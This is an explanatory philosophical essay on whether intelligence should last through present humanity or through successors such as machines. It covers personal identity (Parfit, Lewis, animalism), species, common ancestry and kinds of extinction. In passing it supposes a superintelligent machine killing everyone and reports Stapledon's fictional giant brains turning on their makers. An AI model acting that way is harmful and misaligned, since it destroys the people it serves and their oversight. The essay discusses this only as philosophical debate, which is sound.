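# Should intelligence last through present humanity or through its successors?

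## The question and the cases it covers

Intelligence is the capacity to choose means that achieve ends across many situations. Crows have a little, humans have more, and some machines now have a good deal. Everything known to have had it is perishable. The oldest person on reliable record, Jeanne Calment of France, lived to 122. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and most mammal species die out within a few million years. If intelligent agents still exist a million years from now, they could be people alive today, if medicine could keep them going, their descendants, or new kinds of agent that people build or turn themselves into. Philosophers, biologists and novelists have long argued over which of these would last and which would be worth having.

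The endurance of intelligence means the continued existence of intelligent agents of any kind. This is not much to hope for, because nothing in the definition of intelligence requires consciousness or good values. A machine that ran a whole solar system for ten million years solely to find better chess moves, without feeling anything or caring about anyone, would count. Some people who expect machines to overtake human minds have nonetheless come to hope for intelligence to endure in this sense. They suggest that humanity in its present form may be one stage of a longer process, and that perhaps the aim should be for intelligence to carry on in whatever body or material suits it. The idea is hard to keep clear, because people who hold it tend to add that "we" will carry on, without specifying whether "we" means the living, the species or anything that thinks.

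The question reached a wide public in 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, for the New York Times podcast episode *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel*. After describing enthusiasts who see artificial intelligence as a way out of the mortal body and perhaps as a step towards a successor species, Douthat suggested that Thiel would prefer the human race to endure. According to Complex, Thiel hesitated, Douthat remarked that this was "a long hesitation" and asked again whether the human race should survive, and Thiel replied "Yes". Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* called the interview as a whole "deeply disturbing". It granted that Thiel had said nothing overtly monstrous, but objected to how a man of such wealth and influence treated the largest questions.

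A pause is weak evidence of what anyone believes, and this one can be read charitably. "The human race endures" might mean that people now alive go on living, that there are always people much like them, or that something descended from them exists. Someone can want any of these without wanting the others, so a careful person might well pause to consider which was meant.

### Predicting and preferring

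The New York Times headed one section of the episode "How will the human race evolve? Should it?" These are two questions, and the verb "favour" makes them easy to confuse. Successors are later agents who come to hold the place, resources or influence that an earlier population held. The claim that the endurance of intelligence favours successors may be a prediction that intelligence will last longer if they carry it. Testing that would require looking at how and why people, populations and species die out, and at what new agents would need to keep going. Or it may be an evaluation, that there is good reason to want successors to carry intelligence, which evidence about extinction cannot settle by itself.

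Whether humanity or its successors would last longer is a separate question from which of them should last. A person might think that machines would last a thousand times longer than humans and still want humans to stay. Someone else might conclude that a humanity that never changed would last longest of all and find that prospect dismal.

The two questions affect each other. How long a carrier would last is one consideration in deciding whether to want it, though a million wretched years are not obviously better than a thousand good ones. Preferences also affect predictions, because people will decide, at least in part, which new agents get built and what powers they have. A forecast that successors will take over is therefore partly a forecast about whether humans will let them. Even if evidence shows that fitter forms push out older ones through evolution, it does not follow that we should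 welcome the newer form, as people often conclude. That conclusion needs a further premise about what is good.

### What might last

It also matters what the lasting thing is supposed to be. Three candidates are easy to confuse.

One thing that could last is intelligent activity itself, which includes planning, inventing and working things out, whether or not humans do it. If there are other civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy, intelligent activity may be safe whatever happens on Earth. Someone who cared about nothing else should find that completely comforting, but most people would not. Intelligent activity could also stop and later resume. If humans died out next century and, thirty million years later, the descendants of some raccoon-like animal took up toolmaking and then mathematics, intelligent activity on Earth would have resumed. It would not have endured, because there would have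 been none for thirty million years and the newcomers would have received nothing from humans.

A population is more definite. It is a group of agents who live at the same time, deal with one another, and either replace their members or persist. A population can last without keeping much control over its future. About a thousand mountain gorillas live in the parks of Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Their numbers have risen in recent decades, but they have no say in whether the parks stay open.

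A population's influence, meaning the difference it makes to what happens, can also outlast the population. Nobody has spoken Sumerian as a mother tongue for about four thousand years, yet an hour still has sixty minutes because scholars in ancient Mesopotamia counted in sixties. This influence is weak, and it would have been little comfort to a Sumerian who cared about the city's gods. Stronger kinds are conceivable, such as a constitution that nobody can amend, or children who keep their parents' faith for a hundred generations. When people say that they want humanity to last, they often have in mind some mixture of humans continuing to exist and humans continuing to influence what happens.

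### Five cases

The possible carriers of intelligence differ in many ways, but five cases, none of them a forecast, cover most of what the literature discusses.

In the long-lived case, the same people live for a very long time. For example, a woman born in 1990 is still alive ten thousand years later, in a town where nearly everyone has known nearly everyone else for thousands of years. Doctors replace body parts that wear out. A few people die in accidents, so there are a few children, but one school with thirty pupils serves the whole region. The residents have had ten thousand years to become settled in their beliefs.

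In the generations case, human children continue to replace their parents. A midwife from today would know how to handle a baby born ten thousand years from now. At twenty-five years per generation, about four hundred generations separate that baby from the present, and no one alive then has even a secondhand memory of anyone from the twenty-first century. Of the five cases, only this one has a track record in humans, which spans about twelve thousand generations.

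The slow-change case begins in the same way but runs for longer. Settlers on Mars might, after half a million years, have long-limbed, light-boned descendants who could not stand up on Earth or have children with anyone who lives there. No mother would have given birth to a child of another species. Each generation would have looked like ordinary children to its parents, but the small differences would have added up. The cause could be natural selection or parents who each choose one small genetic alteration. "Slow" refers to the size of the steps.

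In the addition case, built or altered agents live beside humans. An example is a harbour town where human families still run the fishing boats while artificial minds manage the power grid, own some of the houses and sit on the council. A few residents have changed their bodies and brains so much that their cousins are not sure which group they belong to. By definition, humans in this case lose only their monopoly on intelligence, but how well they live depends on how the other agents treat them.

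In the replacement case, the new agents exist instead of humans. For example, machines might run a town's harbour and council centuries after the last human died. They might speak a language that grew out of English and keep a museum about the town's founders. The definition doesn't specify how humans died out. They may have died in a war, or they may have lived in great comfort and had fewer and fewer children until there were none. These histories differ enormously morally, and an argument for accepting one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

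The slow-change case differs from the replacement case in the size of the steps. The Martians changed through twenty thousand small steps, with parents and children overlapping throughout, whereas the machines changed in one or two. Both belong to a human lineage, because a lineage is a chain of populations, each produced by the one before it, and humans would have produced the machines too. Whether the difference in step size should matter is disputed.

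The boundaries between the cases are also gradual. A town of very long-lived people that admits a few newborns each century falls between the long-lived and generations cases. Addition may turn into replacement if the human share of the town keeps shrinking. A handover, in which humans deliberately transfer authority over society to other agents, could happen while humans remain alive and numerous.

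Intelligent activity continues in all five cases. For a person who valued only that, the evaluative question would reduce to predicting how long each case would last. Everyone else has more to consider. The human population clearly survives in the long-lived, generations and addition cases and clearly ends in the replacement case, while the Martian case is disputed. Human survival does not always go with human influence. Humans in the addition case might live much as gorillas do, well protected but without power, while the agents in the replacement case might, at least in principle, continue to pursue things humans cared about.

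### An old idea

The question is older than computers. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". He argued that people were creating their own successors by improving machines year after year, and that in time humans would stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. Butler predicted replacement in rank, if not in numbers, and called for the destruction of every machine, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it. *Last and First Men* (1930), a novel by the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon, follows eighteen human species over some two billion years, starting with present humanity. Some evolve naturally after a disaster has left few survivors, and others are deliberately created by their predecessors.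 The Third Men build giant brains that turn on their makers and then design a species to follow themselves. Stapledon calls all eighteen species "men", which implies a view about who belongs to humanity. *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented successors as an engineering forecast. Moravec regarded future robots as the offspring of human minds and thought that humans could take pride in them as parents do. He also imagined a robot surgeon that would copy a living brain into a computer layer by layer, so that an individual might continue alongside the robots. That operation belongs to the long-lived case if the patient survives it, but is a small act of replacement if the patient dies and a copy wakes up.

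### Whose good counts

Butler and Moravec made rather similar predictions but felt quite differently about them. Such a disagreement may be partly about facts, such as whether the machines would be kind or conscious. Part of it can remain even when people agree on the facts, and moral philosophers have some standard terms for that part.

On the impersonal view, an outcome's value depends on what it contains and not on who is in it. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. Partiality means giving extra weight to one's own people, group or kind because they are one's own.

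Suppose two futures are equally good for everyone alive today. In the first, ten billion humans live at any given time for the next million years. In the second, the people now alive live out their lives and have no children, and then ten billion artificial minds, just as happy and wise, live for the same million years. If happiness and wisdom are the only contents that matter, the two futures are equally good on the impersonal view. Neither is better on the person-affecting view either, but for a different reason. Only the people alive today exist in both futures, and the two are equally good for them. Now suppose the machines last for two million years. If more good lives make an outcome better, the machine future is better on the impersonal view. On the usual form of the person-affecting view, never coming to exist is bad for nobody, so the extra million years make no difference.

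Someone who is partial to humanity may prefer the human future in both versions without being mistaken about how happy the machines would be. Partiality can be combined with either of the other two views. A mother can agree that her child's life is worth no more, from an impersonal standpoint, than any other child's, and still feel entitled to save her own first. It is much less clear whether a whole species can favor its own members in the same way.

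## What it takes for a person to survive

The long-lived case relied on the assumption that a woman born in 1990 could still be alive ten thousand years later. Suppose doctors keep someone alive in her house, under her name, for that long. By the end she remembers nothing from her first few thousand years, speaks a language that did not exist when she was young, and has no interest in anything she loved at thirty. People alive today who like the sound of that town presumably like it because they would be living there, but it is less obvious than it seems that the residents would be them.

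"She's a different person now" usually means only that someone has changed a great deal. A man who comes out of prison a different person is still the man who went in, and he still owes what he owed. The harder question is about numerical identity, or whether the person before and the person after are one individual or two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry, Eric Olson, a philosopher at the University of Sheffield, separates this from the question of what sort of person someone is, and points out that a person must still exist to have become a different sort of person.

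### Organisms and minds

Olson is a leading defender of animalism, the view that each of us is a living human organism and survives as long as that organism does. Human organisms start as embryos and can go on living with no mental life. An animalist therefore accepts that each of us was once a foetus and might end up in a permanent vegetative state. Animalism also allows for people who are not animals, so gods or intelligent robots, if they exist, may be people too, with their own conditions for survival.

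The rival psychological approach goes back to John Locke, who in the 1690s defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same thing at different times. In the simplest version, a past person is you if and only if you can remember an experience she had. Olson illustrates an old objection with a student who pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and in old age she remembers her law career but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, so the student must be the old woman. But the test also implies that the student and the old woman are different people.

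Chains of memory solve this problem, because the old woman remembers being someone who remembered being the student. But nobody remembers anything during dreamless sleep, so even the improved test leaves it unclear whether the person asleep in your bed last night was you. The American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replaced memory with causal dependence. You believe today that Paris is in France largely because you believed it yesterday, and you still held that belief while you slept. Psychological continuity in this broader sense consists of overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character, in which later states depend causally on earlier ones.

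### Transplants and spare parts

In ordinary life the two views almost always agree about which person is which. Philosophers separate them by imagining a surgeon who moves Maria's brain into Joan's emptied skull. The patient who wakes up remembers Maria's childhood and asks for Maria's husband. On the psychological approach, she is Maria in a new body. On the usual animalist account, the surgeon has moved an organ from one animal to another, as in a liver transplant. The patient is therefore Joan, now badly mistaken about her own past, and Maria is the animal left without a brain.

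Most people side with the first verdict on the transplant. Olson admits that this counts against his view but thinks other considerations outweigh it. A healthy human organism has a working brain and gives every sign of thinking. If you are something other than the organism in your chair, there seem to be two thinkers in the chair, and you have no way of telling which one you are. Shoemaker answered that human organisms, strictly speaking, do not think. This is hard to accept, since it seems to follow that dogs do not think either. Neither side has persuaded the other.

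People in the long-lived town would need many replacement body parts, though not transplants. Organisms replace their own matter all the time, and in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli adopts a proposal from the philosophy of biology that explains how they survive this. On this proposal, a human organism lasts as long as its internal organisation is continuous enough, even if no part of it is permanent. An animalist should therefore accept that a person can survive receiving a kidney grown from their own cells, or a patch of new neurons, just as they survive the healing of a cut.

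*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) discusses thinkers who hope to live indefinitely by gradually replacing the nervous system with artificial parts, partly because brains decay within decades and microchips need not. If each new circuit does what the old neuron did, the patient's beliefs and intentions continue without a break, and many defenders of the psychological approach would say that the patient has survived. Others think survival requires a living brain. Some animalists hold that we are essentially living organisms, and for them the treatment seems fatal. Once nothing in the body metabolises, no living organism is left, so the patient must have died at some point in a series of successful operations, though nobody could say when. On this view, the town would have passed from the long-lived case to the replacement case without anyone noticing the deaths.

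### Parfit and the divided patient

Halfway through such a treatment, with half her brain replaced, a patient might ask whether the person who wakes up will be her. The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this question need not have a yes-or-no answer, though it is natural to think it must. He compared people with nations. Someone who knows everything about England before and after 1066 can still ask whether it was the same nation, but they would only be choosing how to use the word, since there is no further fact to discover. Parfit thought that a person's continued existence likewise consists only of physical and psychological continuities. He thought it could involve more only if there were something like an indivisible soul, for which he saw no evidence.

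The argument depends on two of Parfit's terms. Psychological *connectedness* consists of direct links, such as those between a memory and the experience remembered, an intention and the act that carries it out, or a trait at forty and the same trait at fifty. It comes in degrees and fades over time. Psychological *continuity* consists of overlapping chains of such links, each of them strong enough. In *Reasons and Persons*, a link between one day and the next is strong if it includes at least half as many direct connections as hold over a day in nearly every actual life. Parfit's earlier paper *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* explains that continuity defined in this way has no degrees, since a chain of the required strength either exists or does not. The old woman in the library story is continuous with the student, though barely connected with her.

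In the book's most famous argument, surgeons divide a patient's brain. The argument assumes, for simplicity, that each half could support a whole mental life. It is addressed to the patient and runs as follows.

1. People survive with half a brain. Surgeons sometimes remove a hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy.
2. If you would survive a transplant of your whole brain, you would also survive a transplant of one half after the other half had been destroyed.
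3. Suppose that both halves reach new bodies. Two people wake up, known in the literature as Lefty and Righty. Each remembers your life and means to finish your novel.
4. You cannot be both of them, because they are two people and you are one. Nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. So you are neither, and you no longer exist.
5. Yet your relation to Lefty is just what it was in the second step, where it amounted to survival. Righty, waking up down the corridor, takes nothing away from it.
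6. Division therefore gives you everything worth wanting in survival except identity, so identity is not what matters.

Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he called relation R. He expected people to resist the fifth step by asking how ceasing to exist could be as good as surviving. His answer was that "ceasing to exist" here only means that the relation holds twice, and that anyone who feels something is missing is still imagining a further fact. Another philosopher, Michael Woods, suggested to him a subtler worry, that having two continuers might itself be a problem. Both, for example, would expect to go home to the same husband. Parfit allowed that division might be a little worse than ordinary survival, but he compared treating it as no survival at all to claiming that two marriages, because they are not quite as good as one, amount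 to staying single.

McGinn points out in *Bodily Identity* that a body can divide too, so the division case reveals nothing peculiar to persons. The case may show that everything important can remain without identity, but it cannot show by itself that what remains is psychological. To show that, Parfit needs something like the ordinary reaction to the brain transplant. An animalist can also reject the argument's fourth step, on the grounds that if surgeons took only the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, and left the rest working, the patient would still exist, breathing, on the operating table.

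### Two people all along, or the nearest heir

David Lewis of Princeton accepted relation R, and in "Survival and Identity" (1976) he tried to reconcile it with the common-sense belief that what matters is still being there. Lewis thought of a person as spread out in time and made up of short-lived stages. A person is the largest collection of stages in which every stage has relation R to every other. After the operation, Lefty's stages do not have relation R to Righty's, so no single person includes both. There must be two people who share all their stages up to the operation, like two roads that run together before they fork. Uzquiano explains in *Survival and Identity* that we can still count one patient in the waiting room if we count people as one whenever they share their present stage.

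On this account, nobody stops existing when the patient divides. The drawback is that the number of people in the waiting room depends on what surgeons do next week. Parfit compared this to claiming that East and West Germany were already two nations before 1945. In his sharper objection, Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives another forty years. Before the operation, Lefty's present stage has relation R to Righty at seventy. If relation R is what matters in survival, Lefty has what matters, even though he is dead by then and only Righty is alive.

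Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that before the operation Lefty and Righty share a brain and therefore every thought, so they cannot think "let me survive" on behalf of only one of them. The most they can want is "let at least one of us survive", and that desire is satisfied. He offered a test borrowed from a science-fiction novel by Justin Leiber, in which a company records your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thought that anyone who would be content with that insurance already has the weaker desire. The reply is consistent, but Lewis himself called the shared desire only imperfectly commonsensical, which is a large concession for a theory meant to rescue common sense.

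In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick argues that a later person is you if she continues you closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. Whether she is you may therefore depend on who else exists. Nozick introduced the idea with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis scattered. A few members who kept meeting in Istanbul might rightly say that they were the Circle, provided that no larger group had kept meeting in America.

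When the patient divides evenly, Lefty and Righty tie, so neither is the patient. If Righty receives a damaged half and loses most of the memories, Lefty is the closest continuer and the patient survives as Lefty. If a machine copies a woman's mind and leaves her unharmed, she remains herself, whereas on a strict rule against branching the copying might kill her. Olson mentions in an older version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that such "best-candidate" theories try to avoid this result. But the oddity that Parfit exploited remains, because whether Lefty is you can depend on whether a porter drops the box containing the other half of your brain. Anyone who finds that incredible has a reason to agree with Parfit that identity is not the important thing.

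### Methuselah

Nobody has ever divided in this way, and perhaps nobody will, but everyone changes slowly, and over a long enough life the change would be very large. Lewis's example was Methuselah, who lived to 969 according to Genesis. Lewis supposed that connectedness eventually runs out, and he picked 137 years as the limit just to have a definite number. Since all the stages of one person must have relation R to one another, no person can then last longer than 137 years. Methuselah's body therefore belongs to about seven people in succession, and to many more who overlap them, because a new stretch of 137 years can start at any moment. It still makes sense to count one man at any given time.

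Most psychological theorists do not go this far. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) describes the standard position: a future person can be you even if no direct connection is left between you. Parfit agreed about identity. He thought a person ends only when continuity breaks, and Methuselah's never does. In 1971 he had imagined beings with everlasting bodies whose memories and characters change gradually, so that direct connections hold only over limited periods. He suggested that such beings could speak of a series of *successive selves*. "My earlier self" would then refer to a part of life with which the speaker felt little connection, much as a historian speaks of medieval England without supposing it was a different country. The speaker would decide where one self ended and the next began.

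To illustrate how quickly psychological connections might fade, suppose that 90% of those present at the start of each decade survive to the end of it. The 90% is an assumption, since nobody has measured any such rate. After *t* years the surviving share is 0.9 raised to the power *t*/10. A second column shows the share for a much more retentive mind.

| Years elapsed | Share left if 90% survive each decade | Share left if 99% survive each decade |
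|---|---|---|
| 70 | 48% | 93% |
| 137 | 24% | 87% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 37% |
| 10,000 | effectively none | 0.004% |

At the first rate, a person at the end of an ordinary life keeps about half of her connections to her early childhood. After five centuries, she keeps one in two hundred, and her relation to her younger self is much like a successor's. A stranger who had read her old diaries would know more about her youth than she does. She still has the same house, savings and name, but she uses them for purposes her younger self might not recognise.

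The weakest assumption is that connections fade at a constant rate. A few things, such as a mother tongue or a quick temper, might never fade. If 5% of the connections were permanent, about 5.5% would remain after five centuries and about 5% after ten thousand years. Technology might also slow the loss. *The Slow Death of the Self*, a post on the life-extension site Fight Aging!, treats ordinary forgetting as a disability that goes unnoticed because everyone has it, and calls for much more effort to cure it. But even the retentive mind in the table has lost nearly everything by the time our woman is ten thousand years old. Perfect memory would not settle whether she survives either, since someone can remember her old ambitions perfectly well and find them silly.

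### Has anyone been replaced?

An animalist will say that the calculation has nothing to do with survival. An organism was born in 1990, and if its life processes have never stopped, that same organism, not a successor, is sitting in the town today. If we are organisms, this is hard to fault as an answer to the question of numerical identity, but it may not give the young woman what she hoped for. *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (Gurba, 2023) attributes to Olson the view that our identity over time is irrelevant to practical matters such as self-concern and moral responsibility. Gurba disagrees, arguing that any account of identity has ethical consequences. But if Olson is right, an animalist can promise the young woman that she will be there in ten thousand years and still leave open whether she has any special reason to care.

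A defender of continuity would look instead at how little changes from one day to the next. A loss of 10% per decade is about 0.003% per day, far too little to break continuity, and there was no day on which one woman was replaced by another. An essay on Big Questions Online similarly argues that someone about to undergo a religious conversion still has reason to care about the convert, and that a life of several thousand years is not relevantly different. Its author would want to live forever if he could.

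The comparison with ordinary life is fair but limited, because a convert usually keeps her friends, her sense of humour and most of her memories. Strong links show that the two ends belong to one chain, but the ends can still be very different, since many small, harmless changes can add up to a large one. The defender of continuity and Lewis disagree about whether belonging to one chain is enough for survival, and the same disagreement will arise over the Mars settlers, whose chain runs through parents and children.

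Parfit thought that connectedness was the more important half of relation R. If he was right, the woman in the town is still the woman born in 1990, but that matters much less than people suppose. He concluded that it need not be irrational to care less about your distant future, provided you do so because less of what you now are will survive into it, and not merely because it is far away. He added that such neglect may still be morally questionable, since later selves have no say in the decision. For example, a resident of the long-lived town could sign a loan at thirty that falls due in nine hundred years. We would ordinarily consider that her own affair, but on Parfit's view it is closer to leaving someone else to repay the loan.

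Self-interest is also the usual reason for wanting the long-lived case, and Weir argues that this creates a problem for its enthusiasts. To show that a person could survive having her brain replaced, they say that a person is just a pattern of continuities. But if Parfit is right about what follows from that, her survival doesn't have the importance that made the treatment attractive. Some philosophers, including Lewis, deny that this follows. Parfit left room for a modest concern for future people who carry on one's plans and memories, which weakens as those connections weaken. Someone with this concern has strong personal reasons to want the next fifty years, and weaker ones to want the century after that. By the year 11,990, her reason to want the woman she has gradually become to be happy is hardly different from her reason to want anyone else to be happy.

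## What it takes for humanity to survive

The Mars settlers in the slow-change case are the population version of the ten-thousand-year-old woman. If nobody is left on Earth by the time the settlers' descendants have become a separate species, whether humanity has survived depends on what "humanity" means, and people use the word for at least four things.

A biologist may use "humanity" to mean the species *Homo sapiens*. A genealogist may mean a lineage, which would include descendants living on Mars and perhaps machines too, since the economist Robin Hanson counts artificial minds among our descendants. Someone who fears that humanity will lose its past probably means a culture, that is, the languages, skills, stories and institutions that people hand down. Others mean a kind of mind that can reason, make things and respond to moral arguments, whatever it is made of.

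Culture and biological descent have sometimes continued without each other. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members are celibate, have kept their culture going since the eighteenth century by taking in converts and orphans, though only a handful of members remain. The Sumerians' language and religion died out, but they very probably have living descendants, possibly including everyone alive today.

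### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin, in "A Radical Solution to the Species Problem" (1974), and the philosopher David Hull, in "A Matter of Individuality" (1978), argued that a species is an individual, as a person or a nation is. It begins at a particular place and time, holds together through reproduction, and eventually ends. Organisms are parts of it, much as cells are parts of a body. Gold is different, because any atom with 79 protons is gold. If all the gold in the universe vanished and an exploding star later made more, gold would exist again. But Hull concluded that if animals exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again from other ancestors, they would be a new species. By the same reasoning, if the raccoon-like toolmakers of thirty million years from now happened to look just like us, they would still not be human.

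On this account, no trait makes anyone human. A newborn who will never speak is human because her parents are, while an alien who can talk is not. Not everyone accepts this account. In 1984 the philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the example of an all-female species of whiptail lizard that arose when two other species interbred. He thought that if it died out and the same two species interbred again, biologists could reasonably say the lizard had returned.

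A species can end by dying out, as the dodo did, or by changing so much that biologists give the later population a new name. Palaeontologists call the second pseudoextinction, because there was no last generation. Real cases are often mixed. Many researchers think that early *Homo erectus*, or something close to it, evolved through intermediate forms into modern humans, while the last of the species died out on Java about 100,000 years ago. The Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, but most people with ancestry outside Africa get one or two per cent of their DNA from them.

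Splitting is harder to classify. The German entomologist Willi Hennig proposed that a species ends whenever it divides, and that both branches are new. By that rule, *Homo sapiens* would end when the Mars settlers became a separate species, even if nobody on Earth had changed. The case of the divided patient raises the same problem. Many biologists prefer to say that the parent species survives if one branch stays much the same, but then they have to decide how much change is too much.

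### Ancestors of everyone or of no one

Over a few thousand years, a father who hopes that his family line will continue is hoping for the same thing as a neighbour who hopes that hers will. Lineage looks more personal than species because the two seem to want different things.

A person has two parents, four grandparents and, *g* generations back, 2 to the power *g* places in the family tree. In a constant population of *n* people, the number of places equals the number of people after log₂ *n* generations. For eight billion people, that is about 33 generations, or 825 years at 25 years per generation. In 1999 the statistician Joseph Chang worked out that if people choose partners at random, the most recent common ancestor of everyone lived about log₂ *n* generations ago. About 1.77 times as far back, which here is 58 generations or 1,450 years, each person was an ancestor of either everyone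 alive today or no one alive today.

Chang's model also gives the probability that a person's line of descendants survives. In a steady population, people have two children on average, and the model lets the number vary by chance. A line dies out only if every child's line does, so the probability *q* of dying out satisfies *q* = e^(−2(1−*q*)), which gives *q* ≈ 0.20. Someone with one child therefore has about an 80% chance of becoming an ancestor of everyone, and someone with two children has about a 96% chance.

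People mostly marry within their own region and group rather than choosing partners at random. Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built two models that included these divisions and still found recent common ancestors. Zimmer (2004), in *More on Common Ancestors*, dates the most recent common ancestor to about 2,300 years ago. Thousands of years before that, each person was an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one. Readers of Zimmer's earlier post doubted that isolated peoples could share so recent an ancestor. Steve Olson replied that this doesn't require long voyages. It is enough if someone from one village occasionally has a child with someone from the next, because the number of descendants grows exponentially.

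If the human population stays connected, a person alive today will, within some thousands of years, be an ancestor of everyone or of no one. Settling Mars could end that connection. If travel between the planets stopped for long enough, a settler born after the last ship might become an ancestor of every Martian and of nobody on Earth. But if the separation comes ten thousand years from now, nearly every person alive today who still has descendants then will be an ancestor of both populations.

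A person may inherit no DNA from a distant ancestor. Fifteen generations back, a family tree has 32,768 places, but a person's DNA comes down from that generation in only about a thousand pieces, so most of those ancestors have contributed none. Hawks explains in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* that this is why common ancestors dated by DNA are so much older than the most recent ancestor everyone shares by descent. The woman from whom everyone inherits their mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to child, lived 100,000 to 200,000 years ago. Over ten thousand years, then, someone who wants her own line to last is hoping for much the same thing as every other parent, which is that there will still be people. She is unlikely to have passed on to any one of them anything they would not have had without her.

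### Extinction with heirs and without

If species can end by becoming something else, "human extinction" is ambiguous too. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of extinction, distinguished several kinds in an essay for Salon (2023). Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. It is also final extinction if no successors take our place. Normative extinction occurs if there are successors but they lack some attribute or capacity that counts. If the Martians were the only people left, that would be terminal extinction without final extinction, as would the replacement case. If the attribute that counts is consciousness, a solar system given over to an unfeeling chess machine would be normative extinction.

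Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, also separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows, roughly as dying differs from being dead. Someone who thinks extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths along the way should not object if humanity contentedly stopped having children. Others may think the empty centuries afterwards are a further loss, but successors complicate this view because the centuries after a replacement are not empty.

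Several philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough that our replacement need not count as human extinction. Toby Ord of Oxford stipulates in *The Precipice* (2020) that if we give rise to "new kinds of moral agents", the word should cover them. Hilary Greaves, in a passage Sauchelli quotes, claims more cautiously that if *Homo sapiens* evolved so far that our successors became a distinct species, that alone would be no cause for concern. With William MacAskill, she goes further and applies "human" to any descendants, biological or not, whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Nick Bostrom uses the widest definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", which includes no condition about morality.

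In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) considers a superintelligent machine that kills everyone on Earth and carries on alone. In the widest sense of "humanity", this would not be human extinction, because at least one piece of Earth-originating intelligent life would remain. Torres thinks people who agree that "human extinction should be avoided" may therefore agree about very little, and would describe some people who use the wide sense as favouring extinction.

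The warning about words is sound, but the accusation needs more support. Someone who uses a wide definition of extinction can still condemn a massacre, and Torres grants that eight billion deaths would still be a catastrophe under that definition. However, the wide definition does obscure the loss of *Homo sapiens* in a peaceful replacement.

### Who "we" are

People often warn that artificial intelligence may kill "us" or destroy "our" future. Sauchelli asks who "we" are, assuming that people care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is their own. Anyone who gives such warnings needs a definition of "we" that includes some of our descendants but excludes dangerous machines. If "we" are only *Homo sapiens*, ordinary evolution will eventually destroy us, but if "we" are everything intelligent that comes from Earth, then a machine that kills everyone counts as one of us.

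Sauchelli imagines a species that evolves from ours after environmental damage and can read our books, speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Many people would deny that we had gone extinct in this case. To capture this, Sauchelli defines a property called H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The proper relation includes ancestry and may also include culture, so a species that could no longer appreciate or develop anything we made might not qualify. The Martians probably have H, but a computer does not because it isn't a biological organism.

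H seems to draw the line in the right place, but Sauchelli finds that it fits badly with the psychological approach to what each of us is. If a person could survive having her mind copied into a computer, she could lose H and go on existing. H would be something she happens to have, like her citizenship. A future without any H-bearers might then still have all of us alive in it. So a person who hopes to live on as an upload cannot consistently define the threat to "us" as a threat to creatures with H.

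One response is to claim that, under the actual laws of nature, the mental states that make us who we are need a biological nervous system. Sauchelli calls the property amended in this way H\*. A critic can reply that the nervous system is still only a means to the mind, which is what counts. A defender may accept that, provided that H\* picks out the right individuals. The psychological approach also adds to the list of existential threats. If memory is essential to our survival, something that wiped everyone's memory would be such a threat, even if every human body stayed alive.

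Animalists can accept H with less trouble. They can say that to be one of us is to be a living organism of some species properly related to *Homo sapiens*, perhaps one that walks upright, uses tools, speaks and passes on a culture. Sauchelli calls this view H-animalism and has two doubts about it. First, the open-ended category "this species or any suitable later one" is an odd candidate for what we fundamentally are. Second, if the air became so poisonous that people could keep their brains working only by gradually replacing the rest of their bodies with artificial parts, an H-animalist would have to call this our extinction, even if the treatment worked and the patients later went back to biological bodies. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would not call it extinction.

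Whether a machine could be one of us depends on the same choice of theory. For animalists and H-animalists, no non-biological machine could be. On a psychological approach that requires biological tissue, an artificial mind grown in such tissue might qualify, but no ordinary computer would. On a functionalist view, which defines mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, a machine with consciousness and the right continuity of mental states could qualify. A future with only such machines might then be better for humanity than one with nobody in it, for example if the machines had tried to save *Homo sapiens* from a disaster and failed. Sauchelli stays neutral between the theories but doubts that current systems qualify, being unconvinced that digital consciousness of our kind is possible.

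Sauchelli's argument shows that "we" needs a definition, but is less convincing that theories of the individual can supply one. It treats "we" as a sum, me plus each of you, and leaves social groups aside. But being the same kind of thing as us is different from being part of what we belong to. A conscious alien with a mind like ours might be one of us in the first sense, but nobody would say that humanity had survived because she was alive on a distant planet. Conversely, an animalist can hold that each person is an organism and that humanity is a culture to which organisms and machines might both contribute.

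### Bodies with reason, culture and flourishing

In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns begins with the group and what people value about it. She compares humanity to a forest. Protecting the Great Sphinx of Giza doesn't require making more sphinxes, but preserving a forest requires making sure new trees replace those that die.

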